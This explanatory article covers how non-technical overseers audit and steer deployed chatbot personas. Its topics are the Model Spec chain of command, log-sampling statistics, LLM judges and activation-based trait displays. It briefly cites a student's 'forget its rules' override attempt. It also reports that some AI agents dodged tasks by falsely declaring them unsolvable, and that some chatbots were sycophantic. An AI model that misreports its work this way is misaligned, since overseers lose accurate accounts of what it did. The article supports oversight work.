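# How people without technical training audit and steer a deployed AI persona

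## AI personas, the people who oversee them, and what control means

An AI persona is a chatbot that keeps the same character, role or identity from one conversation to the next, such as a chemistry tutor, a bot that greets newcomers to an online community, or a chatbot that answers in the name of a living author. The operator is the person or organization that configures and runs the persona, and it chooses and maintains this character. The replies come from a large language model, a program that produces text in response to the text it receives. A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model for general use, and thousands of personas may run on the same one.

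Many people with a stake in a persona's behavior have no training in machine learning. Here, "non-technical overseer" means any such person, whether an expert in the persona's subject, someone the persona represents, or a moderator of the community where it takes part. Operators mostly define personas in ordinary language, so these overseers can read, and sometimes write, the text that shapes one. How well they can audit and steer a persona this way depends on what else goes into it and on whose instructions take precedence.

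### The parts of a persona

*Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that has most of the usual parts and lets schoolteachers build classroom chatbots without programming. Teachers pick the underlying model from a menu, which in the summer of 2026 had six entries, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a small Llama model. The same instructions can produce different behavior on different models, so the site can also show two models' answers side by side.

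The system prompt is the set of written instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On the teachers' site, it is built from what the teacher enters in two text boxes. Under Purpose, the teacher describes the chatbot's goal, role and subject matter. Under Rules, the teacher writes how it should treat students and what it must not do. Plain-language rules like these make up a behavior policy. The software copies both texts into the system prompt, which comes before the earlier conversation and the student's new question.

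The site also has four sliders, for confidence, transparency, formality and assertiveness, each with a low, medium and high setting. They work through the same written instructions, though they look like controls on the model itself. For each setting, the software finds an instruction in a table that an administrator wrote and adds it to the system prompt. So when a teacher moves the assertiveness slider to "high", the administrator has already decided what "high" means.

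The software handles attached documents differently, cutting each file into pieces of 1,000 characters, with an overlap of 200 characters so that a passage at the edge of one piece also appears in the next. It converts each piece and the student's question into lists of 384 numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches pieces whose numbers resemble the question's. The model receives the question and these few extracts instead of the whole handout. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. On this site, the search also runs only when someone has switched it on, so a teacher who has uploaded a correct reference text cannot assume that a given answer drew on it.

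Many deployed personas also have filters, which are separate programs that check a user's message before it reaches the model, or a reply before it reaches the user, and block or replace what they catch. Rewriting the system prompt doesn't change the filters. A filter's refusal can look the same as the model's, so an expert who thinks the persona refuses too often may waste time rewriting the prompt when a filter is the cause.

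| Part | Who normally controls it | What a non-technical overseer can usually do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underlying model | The provider trains, updates and withdraws it; the operator selects it | Choose from a menu, if the operator has one |
| System prompt | The operator writes it; the provider may add instructions of its own | Write or edit rules, if the operator gives access |
| Attached documents | The operator | Supply, correct or remove files |
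| Trait sliders and similar settings | The operator defines what each level means | Pick a level |
| Filters | The provider and the operator | Report a wrong block and wait |

In practice several people may share the operator's role. On the teachers' site, the administrator and the teacher each hold a piece of it.

### Who can overrule whom

A rule in a system prompt can conflict with other instructions, and the model provider decides which should take priority. OpenAI publishes its order of precedence in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, last revised on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. An operator usually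 holds the role OpenAI calls "developer". The maker of a custom GPT, a persona that customers can set up inside ChatGPT, may also hold it, according to the version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

Every principle in the document has one of five levels of authority. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), sets out who can override each:

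- Root principles hold whatever anyone writes in the conversation.
- System principles are OpenAI's to vary, for instance by product or by the user's age. Operators and users cannot change them.
- Developer principles are defaults that an operator can change.
- User principles are defaults that a user can lift with an explicit instruction.
- Guidelines give way without an explicit request, when the context makes it clear that they should.

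Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged this chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. The longer explanations in the 2025 version are therefore still a good guide to how it should work.

Messages also have levels, with the operator's counting at the developer level and the user's at the user level. Under the 2025 text, the model should first gather every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-ranking one, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like a mistake. Suppose a tutor's operator has written "never state the final answer", and a student tells the tutor to forget its rules and give the answer. The student's message ranks below the operator's rule, so the tutor should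 go on giving hints. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version never lets preferences that the model has merely inferred about a user outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.

In the 2025 version, quoted text and tool outputs, such as file search results, have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. An expert who uploads a behavior policy as an attachment, without getting it into the system prompt, may therefore have given the persona a reference rather than a rule it must follow.

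Plain-language rules work only within limits that the provider sets. These limits are wide for matters of character. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI deliberately leaves many details of style and personality open in the October 2026 version of its rulebook, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. An operator can set up a gruff tutor or a debating partner that takes one side. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* contrasts two requests. A user who wants a roast should generally get one, despite a low-ranking policy against abuse, while a user who wants help making a bomb runs into a hard boundary.

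The limits are harder for operators to work with when they cannot see them. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may not know that its own system messages exist or what they contain. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" to which the provider, operator and user each add instructions. The output can reflect all of these instructions, but none of the three parties can see everything the others wrote. An overseer who has read the operator's entire system prompt may still have read only part of what the model received.

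The limits also change. The October 2026 text was the eighth version since May 2024, and in it OpenAI moved its principle on side effects (the unrequested consequences of a model's actions) from the root level down to the user level. A provider can also change a persona by changing the underlying model, even if the operator has changed nothing, and this has happened.

OpenAI wants its models to go beyond the letter of their instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that they need good judgment for situations that no instruction addresses. So where an overseer's behavior policy has a gap, the provider's training fills it, and the overseer may not like the result. OpenAI also concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The Spec's order of authority is a target for training, and deployed chatbots sometimes break rules that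 it should protect.

### Three kinds of overseer

In a hypothetical case, a university clinic asks a counselor who teaches there to check a chatbot that her students practice on. The chatbot plays a patient with depression. An engineer can confirm that it stays in character, keeps the same name and never offers medical advice. The counselor notices that it confides its worst thoughts after two friendly questions. Real patients seldom do this, and students who practice on the chatbot will learn to expect it. She knows how the patient should behave, and much of that knowledge has never been in any document an engineer could upload.

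An author with an AI double has a different kind of knowledge. Her publisher runs a chatbot that talks to readers under her name and has her essays attached as documents. An engineer can compare its replies with the essays, but only the author can tell him that she gave up the argument of one essay years ago, or that she would never discuss her brother with a stranger. She is also an interested party, and may prefer a double that is wittier and more patient than she is. She may therefore approve replies that misrepresent her, a problem that does not arise in the same way for the counselor.

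Another example is a volunteer who moderates a server on Discord, a chat platform where each community has its own server, with its own channels and rules. The server has a bot that answers questions and joins conversations. One evening the bot cheerfully explains a piece of community history, and two members who fell out over that episode start fighting again. The log shows a polite and correct message, but the moderator knows who was in the channel, which insults are affectionate in this group, and which innocent-looking question was bait.

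None of this knowledge gives a person's instructions more authority. Under the Model Spec, an instruction's authority depends on the channel through which it arrives. The counselor's correction has developer-level authority if she can put it in the system prompt, and user-level authority if she types it into the chat. The moderator who tells the bot in a public channel to drop the subject has no more authority than the two people fighting, unless the operator has given moderators a settings page or told the model to follow their instructions. Being the person portrayed gives the author no authority under the Model Spec, and any standing she has comes from a contract with the publisher.

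The October 2026 version contains a new root-level principle in favor of human oversight. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT, as the document now calls the model, should cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or shut it down. This leaves open how an author or a volunteer moderator would get that authority.

### Auditing and steering

Auditing a persona means finding out what it does and comparing that with what it should do. Steering it means changing what it does from now on. People can often do only one of these. A moderator may be able to read every message a bot has posted but have no way to change what it posts next, while a teacher may be able to set rules for a bot but not read the students' chats with it. Auditing also requires a standard, and overseers can disagree about it. For example, an author's publisher may be satisfied with an AI double of her that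 she finds embarrassing.

Most audits rely on the conversation log, the stored record of what users and the persona said. The operator normally holds the log and decides who may read it, and users' privacy is a fair reason to restrict access. A log of only the visible messages may lack the system prompt in use at the time, the extracts that a file search retrieved, and any reply that a filter blocked. Without these, an overseer can see what the persona said but will often have to guess why.

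Few people can read ten thousand conversations, so operators increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades another model's conversations. An expert with no technical training can write the judge's instruction, such as "answer yes if the tutor gave away the solution", and the judge applies it to each conversation. The Fact Check button on the teachers' site does something similar on a smaller scale, sending a single reply to a separate model to be checked. The judge may misinterpret its instruction, so somebody has to compare some of its labels with a person's labels for the same conversations.

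### Five tests of control

"Control" covers several abilities that a tool may or may not provide. The five tests below distinguish them. These tests are this reference's own and do not come from a published standard.

1. Seeing: can the overseer find out how the persona behaves with its actual users, beyond a demonstration?
2. Judging: can the overseer tell good behavior from bad reliably enough to act on the verdict?
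3. Changing: can the overseer alter the behavior, directly or through someone who is bound to respond?
4. Checking: can the overseer find out whether the change worked, and whether it spoiled something else?
5. Stopping: can the overseer take the persona out of service, or make the operator do so, soon enough to matter?

The tests follow the order of an ordinary correction, but they are independent of each other. A Discord moderator with permission to remove members can remove a bot from the server within seconds, and so passes the test of stopping, even without having read the bot's rules or being able to change them.

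Someone who can change a persona's instructions may still be unable to check whether it follows them. Suppose a newspaper has a chatbot on its website that answers questions about its reporting. An editor reads in an extract from the chatbot's log that it has been speculating about a defendant's guilt. She opens the settings page and replaces "be careful with court cases" with "never suggest that a defendant is guilty before the verdict". The settings page shows that the new rule was saved. She then asks the chatbot two questions about the trial and gets two careful answers, but readers will ask in ways that she has not thought of, and the same question can get a different answer tomorrow. She cannot tell whether the chatbot is following her rule until the company that runs it sends her the next quarterly extract from the log.

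Neumann and colleagues identify two assumptions behind attempts to govern AI through written instructions: that reading the instructions reveals what the system is meant to do, and that writing a constraint into them makes the system follow it. The editor's settings page supports only the first assumption. Because she wrote the sentence herself and can reread it whenever she likes, she can easily believe that the chatbot obeys it, which is the "false sense of control" that Neumann and colleagues warn about. She may also fail the test of stopping, because if the chatbot declares the defendant guilty on a Saturday night, she will need to reach someone at the company to stop it.

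## What reading a sample of conversations can reveal

Non-technical overseers mostly read samples of a persona's conversation log, such as the quarterly extract that the newspaper editor waits for. Reading a sample requires no software or technical training. How much it reveals depends mainly on how many conversations it contains and how they were chosen.

### How many conversations to read

Suppose that a share *p* of a persona's conversations contain a failure, such as a tutor giving away the answer, and that an overseer picks *n* conversations at random and reads them. Each has a chance of 1 − *p* of being free of failures. The chance that all *n* are clean is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

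1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one conversation in 1,000 is a failure and the overseer reads 200, her chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, she has to read about 3,000.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when an overseer reads *n* conversations and finds no failures. The 95% limit is the rate *p* at which a sample would contain no failures only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An overseer who finds no failures in 200 conversations can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. If the persona has 10,000 conversations a month, there could still be about 150 failures a month.

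| Conversations read | Chance of seeing a failure if 1 in 100 fails | If 1 in 1,000 fails | If 1 in 10,000 fails | Upper bound if none fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the reader recognizes every failure she sees. If she notices only 70% of them, the bound after 200 clean conversations rises from 1.5% to about 2.1%. The figures also assume that the conversations were chosen at random, so a sample the operator picked by hand supports no bound. Conversations from the same person tend to resemble each other, so 200 of them from five heavy users may reveal little about anyone else. The bound applies only to the period sampled, and stops applying once the provider updates the underlying model.

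Some failures matter even if they happen once. For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) read two logs of students' prompts to classroom chatbots, one with 282 prompts from a single science class and one with 26,525 from a chatbot that several teachers used. They noticed one student's question, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" A random sample of 200 prompts from the two logs would have had less than a 1% chance of including it.

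### Choosing where to look

An overseer can find many more failures by reading the conversations most likely to contain one. Suppose a school's tutor has had 50,000 conversations and gave away the answer to a graded exercise in 50 of them. An LLM judge screens the whole log and catches 80% of the failures, which is 40. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 49,950 conversations, which is 999. A teacher who reads 200 of the 1,039 flagged conversations, picked at random, will find 7.7 failures on average. If she picked 200 at random from the whole log, she would find 0.2 on average, and most of the time she would find none. Although about 96% of the flagged conversations contain no failure, she finds nearly 40 times as many failures by reading from that group.

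The other 10 failures are among the 48,961 conversations that the judge passed. If the teacher read a random 200 of those, she would have only a 4% chance of finding a failure, so a small random sample will rarely catch the few failures that a fairly good judge misses. It is much better at revealing a common problem that nobody told the judge to look for. Suppose the tutor also teaches long division by a method that the school has dropped, in 1,000 of the 50,000 conversations. Nothing in an instruction about giving away answers would lead a judge to flag these. A random 200 from the whole log would contain about four of them on average, and would have a 98% chance of containing at least one. If the teacher has time to read only 200, she could take half from the flagged pile and half from the whole log. She would still find about four of the giveaways, and would have an 87% chance of seeing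 the division problem.

She also needs the random half to estimate how often the tutor fails. Almost 4% of the flagged conversations are failures, but the rate across all conversations is 0.1%.

Sampling separately by bot, user or topic makes sense when a small group matters and a random sample would mostly miss it. If only 50 of the 10,000 conversations in an operator's log are with one particular bot, a random sample of 200 has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them. Such imbalances occur in practice, as in EduWild, a collection of transcripts from deployed chatbots. Where a few users account for most of the log, an overseer can pick users first and then read one conversation from each. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, give the example of mental health crises, which may make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations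 but deserve a much larger share of the reading.

Anyone who samples this way has to weight the results afterwards. If a reviewer reads 100 crisis conversations and finds 10 failures, then reads 100 others and finds one, the raw failure rate is 5.5%. But crises are only 5% of the log, so the weighted rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.5%.

Readers in a hurry tend to read only the beginning of a long conversation, so they can miss failures that come later. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges rate how relevant each turn in failed interactions was to the failure. Across five datasets, which included customer support and appointment booking, the judges rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant. The first of these came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through. Most of these failures were uncompleted tasks, which naturally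 show up late, whereas a persona can break character in its first reply. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the start and end of some transcripts, and about five turns on either side of a moment of interest.

The gain from choosing what a reviewer reads may be far smaller in practice than in the tutoring example. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured it on questions about companies' financial filings, where a program could check the answers. The model, Qwen3-8B, got about 30% of them wrong. A reviewer who checks a random 20% of the answers will catch 20% of the errors. Wang ranked the answers with a probe, a small statistical model that estimates from the AI model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong, and checking the top-ranked 20% caught 45% of the errors. Ranking them by the model's own assessment of whether its answer was true gave 37%. In a batch of 100 answers with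 30 errors, a reviewer who checks 20 would find six errors at random and 13 or 14 with the probe. Even a perfect ranking would find only 20, so the possible gain is limited when errors are common enough for random reading to find plenty.

The probe requires access to the model's internals, which operators who rent a model from a provider usually don't have. It also did worse when Wang trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another.

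Wang's data are also evidence against checking an answer by asking the same question again, as overseers often do. Wang had the model answer questions eight more times and estimated that for 19% of all questions, the original answer was wrong even though all eight repeats agreed with it.

### Whether reviewers agree, and whether a judge agrees with them

Reviewers often disagree about whether a conversation contains a failure. Two reviewers can check how far they share a standard by independently labeling the same conversations. The percentage of matching labels is misleading when failures are rare. If two moderators read the same 200 conversations and each flags 10, with four in common, their labels match on 188 conversations (the four both flagged and the 184 both passed). That is 94% agreement, but they agreed on only four of the 16 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

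Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the reviewers' actual agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each had assigned labels at their usual rate without reading anything. Each moderator flags 5% of conversations, so by chance both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% and both would pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. That makes *p*ₑ 0.905, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A third moderator who flagged nothing would agree with either colleague on 95% of the conversations but have a kappa of 0.

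Kappa is higher for clear-cut questions, such as whether two numbers match, than for harder ones, such as whether a tutor was condescending. To check the program that graded the financial answers, Wang gave an LLM judge 60 answers that the program had marked right and 60 that it had marked wrong. The judge agreed with the program on 54 of the first group and 56 of the second. That is an agreement rate of 0.917, compared with 0.5 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.83.

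A low kappa often means that the rule is vague, though it can also mean that a reviewer was careless. Dubois and colleagues recommend going through the disagreements and rewriting the ambiguous categories. A high kappa shows only that the reviewers share a standard. Two engineers might agree perfectly that the counselor's simulated patient behaves well, and both miss that it confides too soon.

Checking an LLM judge against people works in much the same way. Dubois and colleagues describe a procedure in which the judge labels the log first. People then label a sample of conversations from every category the judge used, including conversations it passed, without seeing its verdicts. One careful person is enough for factual matters, but tone or harm calls for several. Recall (the share of real failures that the judge caught) and precision (the share of its flags that were right) are more useful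 here than overall accuracy. The judge in the tutoring example has a recall of 80% and a precision of 4%. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but a judge that passed every conversation would score 99.9%.

A judge's recall is hard to estimate for rare failures. If people have found 10 failures and the judge caught eight of them, its true recall could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, finding 10 by random reading would take about 10,000 conversations. Dubois and colleagues suggest screening with a broader question first and having people label the results, or adding synthetic examples. Screening still leaves out any failures the broader question misses, and synthetic examples may be easier to judge than real conversations.

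The guide's own example shows how much of this work is reading and writing. Its researchers wanted to know how often AI agents refused to attempt cybersecurity tasks. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that were worded differently, so they wrote definitions of four degrees of refusal for an LLM judge. The judge matched a researcher's labels 99% of the time. When they reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents avoided a task by declaring it unsolvable, and they added this case to one of the definitions. An expert without programming skills could have made that correction. According to the guide, the judge also has to be checked again whenever someone changes its underlying model.

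### Tools that group and summarize logs

Unlike an LLM judge, which answers a question somebody has thought to ask, Anthropic's Clio is designed to find patterns that nobody has thought to look for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first answers a general question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and software groups answers that are close in meaning. A model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary, and the system arranges the groups from broad to narrow so that an analyst can browse them. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

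Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote questions for the tool to answer using roughly 250,000 conversations. Even these experienced researchers had trouble wording their questions. A badly phrased question can produce misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks.

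Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how the summaries can mislead. If a question asks what went wrong and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will name a problem in every conversation. Group titles also tend to exaggerate, so simple agreement with a user may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy". About 3% of conversations fit their group's description poorly, but that figure comes from tests on topics. The original tests did not cover judgments of the model's behavior, which a persona's overseer needs. Anthropic advises against using the groups to measure how often any harm occurs.

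The system also discards any group with too few users or conversations to protect privacy, so a persona's overseers would never see a single disastrous conversation on its own. The pilot covered only people who used Claude through Anthropic's own consumer products, not customers who build on Claude through its programming interface, as operators of personas commonly do. The author with an AI double, for example, could not use the tool to find out what her double tells readers.

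Docent, Transluce's tool for analyzing transcripts of AI agents, is open to outsiders and accepts questions in plain language. According to *Analysis Plans*, part of Docent's documentation, the user gives the question to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. The agent writes a script that selects transcripts and has language models read them. The results appear on a web page with links to the transcripts. Installing Docent, loading a log and recording human labels all involve commands or code. The web page is read-only, so users have to return to the coding agent to change an analysis. Users can make their results public, so an engineer could run the analysis and an expert could read it, follow the links and object to the findings. The documentation also advises asking for data instead of asking a model to confirm a suspicion, because a model asked to compare two transcripts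 is likely to report a difference even when there is none.

The guide by Dubois and colleagues relies on Inspect Scout, an open-source program that people operate through code, but several of the guide's seven steps require no coding. A lay reviewer can decide what the analysis is for, read transcripts, turn a vague worry into a precise question and write the definitions. Once an engineer has set up the program, the reviewer can also enter labels on a screen.

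A person without technical training would need help to get from a raw log to a result with any of these tools. On their own, they can read a random sample of conversations and keep a tally in a spreadsheet. They can also paste a transcript into an ordinary chatbot and ask what went wrong, which Dubois and colleagues suggest as a way to explore. This shares a user's conversation with another company, and the chatbot's answer needs checking like any other judge's.

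### The cost of reading everything

Reading every message removes the uncertainty of sampling, and researchers did this for Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used it during the trial, for an average of six hours each. Clinicians manually reviewed every message Therabot sent, according to Moore, Grabb and colleagues' *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). They did this after the replies had gone out, so the review found inappropriate replies but did not prevent them. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that staff contacted participants to correct these replies.

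*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports an average of 260 messages per participant, or about 27,600 in all. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something the chatbot, Therabot, had written. If each message received one reply, staff made roughly one correction for every 2,100 replies, and a random sample of 200 replies would have had about a 9% chance of including any of the 13 they corrected. At half a minute per exchange, reading everything would take 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks. The participants were also comparatively low-risk, since Moore and colleagues note that the trial had screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis.

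*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, rates Therabot's supervision as the most rigorous it found. Most of the other studies it covered reported no human monitoring.

The two teachers Khoo and colleagues interviewed agreed that reading every student's chat history was unfeasible, and they wanted software to flag problems. At half a minute per exchange, the 282 prompts from one science class would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes to read. The larger classroom log had 26,525 prompts, which made it about as long as the log from the whole Therabot trial. That trial had a research team to read the conversations, but a teacher would have to fit the reading around preparing lessons.

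Automatic alerts are the usual compromise between reading every conversation and reading none. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none required an urgent phone call. The researchers had deliberately made the alerts sensitive and had excluded people at higher risk, so they could not tell how much work a more troubled group would create. To find conversations that should have set off an alert but didn't, someone still has to read a sample of the ones that weren't flagged.

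### The privacy of the people in the log

People tell chatbots things they would not tell the person reading the log. One teacher observed that students "feel very safe because they're just communicating with a chatbot", and the logs contain questions about sex that few children would ask an adult. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that participants in the Therabot trial had agreed to let researchers monitor their messages. But a student or a member of a Discord server may not know that anyone reads what they type.

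Removing names and account numbers helps, but the details of a story can still identify the person who told it. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify even a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. By that standard, most conversations on a small Discord server are private no matter what the operator deletes, because a moderator will recognize the people in them. Summaries expose less than transcripts, and outside specialists who spent two weeks attacking the results of Anthropic's pilot failed to identify any user. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that summaries of this kind can still leak private facts about a person. Overseers who see only summaries, as parents do on some companies' dashboards, also can't check them against what the persona wrote.

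Anonymizing also removes information that an audit needs. The classroom logs had no student IDs, so Khoo and colleagues could not determine how many students had written the prompts. A teacher would respond differently to fifty crude questions from one bored child than to one question each from fifty curious children. Without IDs, an overseer also cannot sample by user or see whether a persona's treatment of someone worsens over several weeks. The researchers who found the question about being a mistake could not tell which child had asked it. An operator can avoid some of these losses by replacing each name with a code and letting one trusted person, such as a school counselor, hold the key.

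## Experiments with displays of a persona's traits

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have built a display that uses activity inside a model to estimate how strongly its persona is expressing traits such as empathy or toxicity. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), they gave it to people who were designing a chatbot. In a follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), the same team tested it on people chatting with personas that the researchers had written. Neither study required technical skill from its participants.

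### How the display works

A language model turns the words of a message into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the human brain, and they are about as hard to read. But some traits seem to correspond to directions in the activations. For example, as a model's replies become more empathetic, its activations tend to shift in the same direction.

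To find the direction for empathy, the MIT team had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write five pairs of contrasting system prompts. In one pair, the first prompt calls for compassion and genuine care, and the second calls for detachment and a focus on facts alone. Claude also wrote 40 questions likely to bring out empathy, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. The model behind the personas, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered every question under each of the 10 prompts, producing 400 replies. An LLM judge then discarded the replies that didn't follow their prompt.

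The team averaged the activations over all the empathetic replies, did the same for the unempathetic ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a trait vector, **v**, which points from unempathetic toward empathetic. To score a persona during a conversation, the software takes the model's activations, **a**, at the end of the user's latest message and calculates how far they lie in the direction of **v**:

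*s* = **a**·**v** / ‖**v**‖²

Here **a**·**v** means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. ‖**v**‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in **v**, and dividing by it makes the scores of different traits easier to compare. The score is ready before the reply appears.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average is (5, 3) for empathetic replies and (1, 1) for unempathetic ones. Then **v** is (4, 2), and ‖**v**‖² is 16 + 4 = 20. If the activations before the next reply are (1, 3), then **a**·**v** is 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, and the score is 10/20, or 0.5. If the user changes the subject and the activations become (−2, 1), then **a**·**v** is −8 + 2 = −6, and the score falls to −0.3.

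Raw scores have different ranges for different traits. To find each trait's range, the team simulated conversations under system prompts designed to push the trait to its extremes. The software divides a positive score by the highest score from these simulations and a negative score by the lowest, and caps the result at 1. For example, if the highest empathy score was 0.8, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.63, and the display shows the persona as 63% empathetic.

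The scores appear in a circular chart beside the chat. Each of the six traits has two opposite wedges, such as "sycophantic" (telling users what they want to hear) and "honest", and a longer wedge means a higher score. Colors mark the traits as desirable, potentially harmful or stylistic. A panel below the chart shows one trait through the conversation, with a dot for each turn placed between the two opposites. Clicking a dot restores the chart for that turn and scrolls the chat to the message that came before the change. After each message, the software also identifies the trait that changed most and adds a "Behavioral Swing" notice to the chat.

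To check the scores, the team had Claude write system prompts that expressed each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores rose almost linearly with the intended level, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits (1 would be a perfect fit). Three people, including one of the study's authors, also rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average.

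### The first study: designing a companion

In the first study, 80 people each designed a chatbot to provide emotional support in difficult times. They wrote its system prompt, predicted how strongly it would express eight traits, and chatted with it for 10 minutes. They could revise the prompt during the chat. Before chatting, 42 of them saw the circular chart for their prompt, and the others saw only definitions of the traits. This early version used a smaller Llama model and scored only the system prompt, so the chart didn't change during the chat.

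Participants predicted how strongly their chatbots would show 16 qualities, the opposite ends of eight traits. One quality, "toxic", never registered in the scores. Participants misjudged 11 of the other 15, mostly by being too optimistic. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. They also greatly underestimated how serious the chatbots would be.

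Still, on all 15 qualities, people who predicted more of a quality tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Much of the error was in the size of the numbers they predicted. The rating form may have added to this error, because each pair of opposites shared one scale from 0 to 10, leaving only five steps in either direction. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting these coarse ratings may have made the predictions look too extreme.

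The chart did not change how people revised their chatbots. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with it and 1.58 without it, and the finished chatbots scored similarly in both groups. Participants still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and were keen to use it again. The task may have been too easy for the chart to make a difference, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable supportive chatbot.

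In one case the chart seems to have given a useful warning. A participant who had asked for truth and honesty saw from the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing them, and then received false information. This may have been luck, because in this version the scores for hallucination and sycophancy, the opposites of truthfulness and honesty, followed the intended levels only loosely (R² of 0.34 and a little under 0.6).

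After chatting, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbots more (5.60 out of 7) than people who had not (5.13). Karny and colleagues conclude that the display raised trust, but the evidence is thin, because the group with the chart had started out slightly more trusting and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. If the chart did raise trust, that could be a problem for an overseer, because people who saw it became no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior, and there was no sign that it helped them build a better chatbot. Trusting a chatbot more without gaining more control over it is close to the false sense of control that Neumann and colleagues warn about.

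### The second study: no display, a fixed one or an updating one

In the 2026 study, 246 participants chatted with two personas for 10 minutes each. One was an assistant instructed to obey the user, and the other was a bold role-player that would voice opinions and take on any character. Before each chat, participants read the persona's system prompt and rated how strongly the persona would express the six traits, on scales from −10 to +10. They rated the traits again after the chat.

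Nobody had a display during the first chat. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to have no display, 85 to have a fixed chart calculated from the system prompt alone, and 80 to have the chart and panel that updated after every message.

The study's main outcome is calibration error, the gap between a person's ratings and the model's trait scores. It is the square root of the average squared gap across the six traits:

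error = √[ (1/6) × Σ(rating − score)² ]

After conversion, ratings and scores both run from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.6 means they typically differ by six points on the participants' scale.

In the first chat, when nobody had a display, people rated the persona less accurately after talking to it than before. Their error, measured against the score for the system prompt, rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player. The errors after the chat were about as large when measured against the average score over the conversation (0.64 and 0.69).

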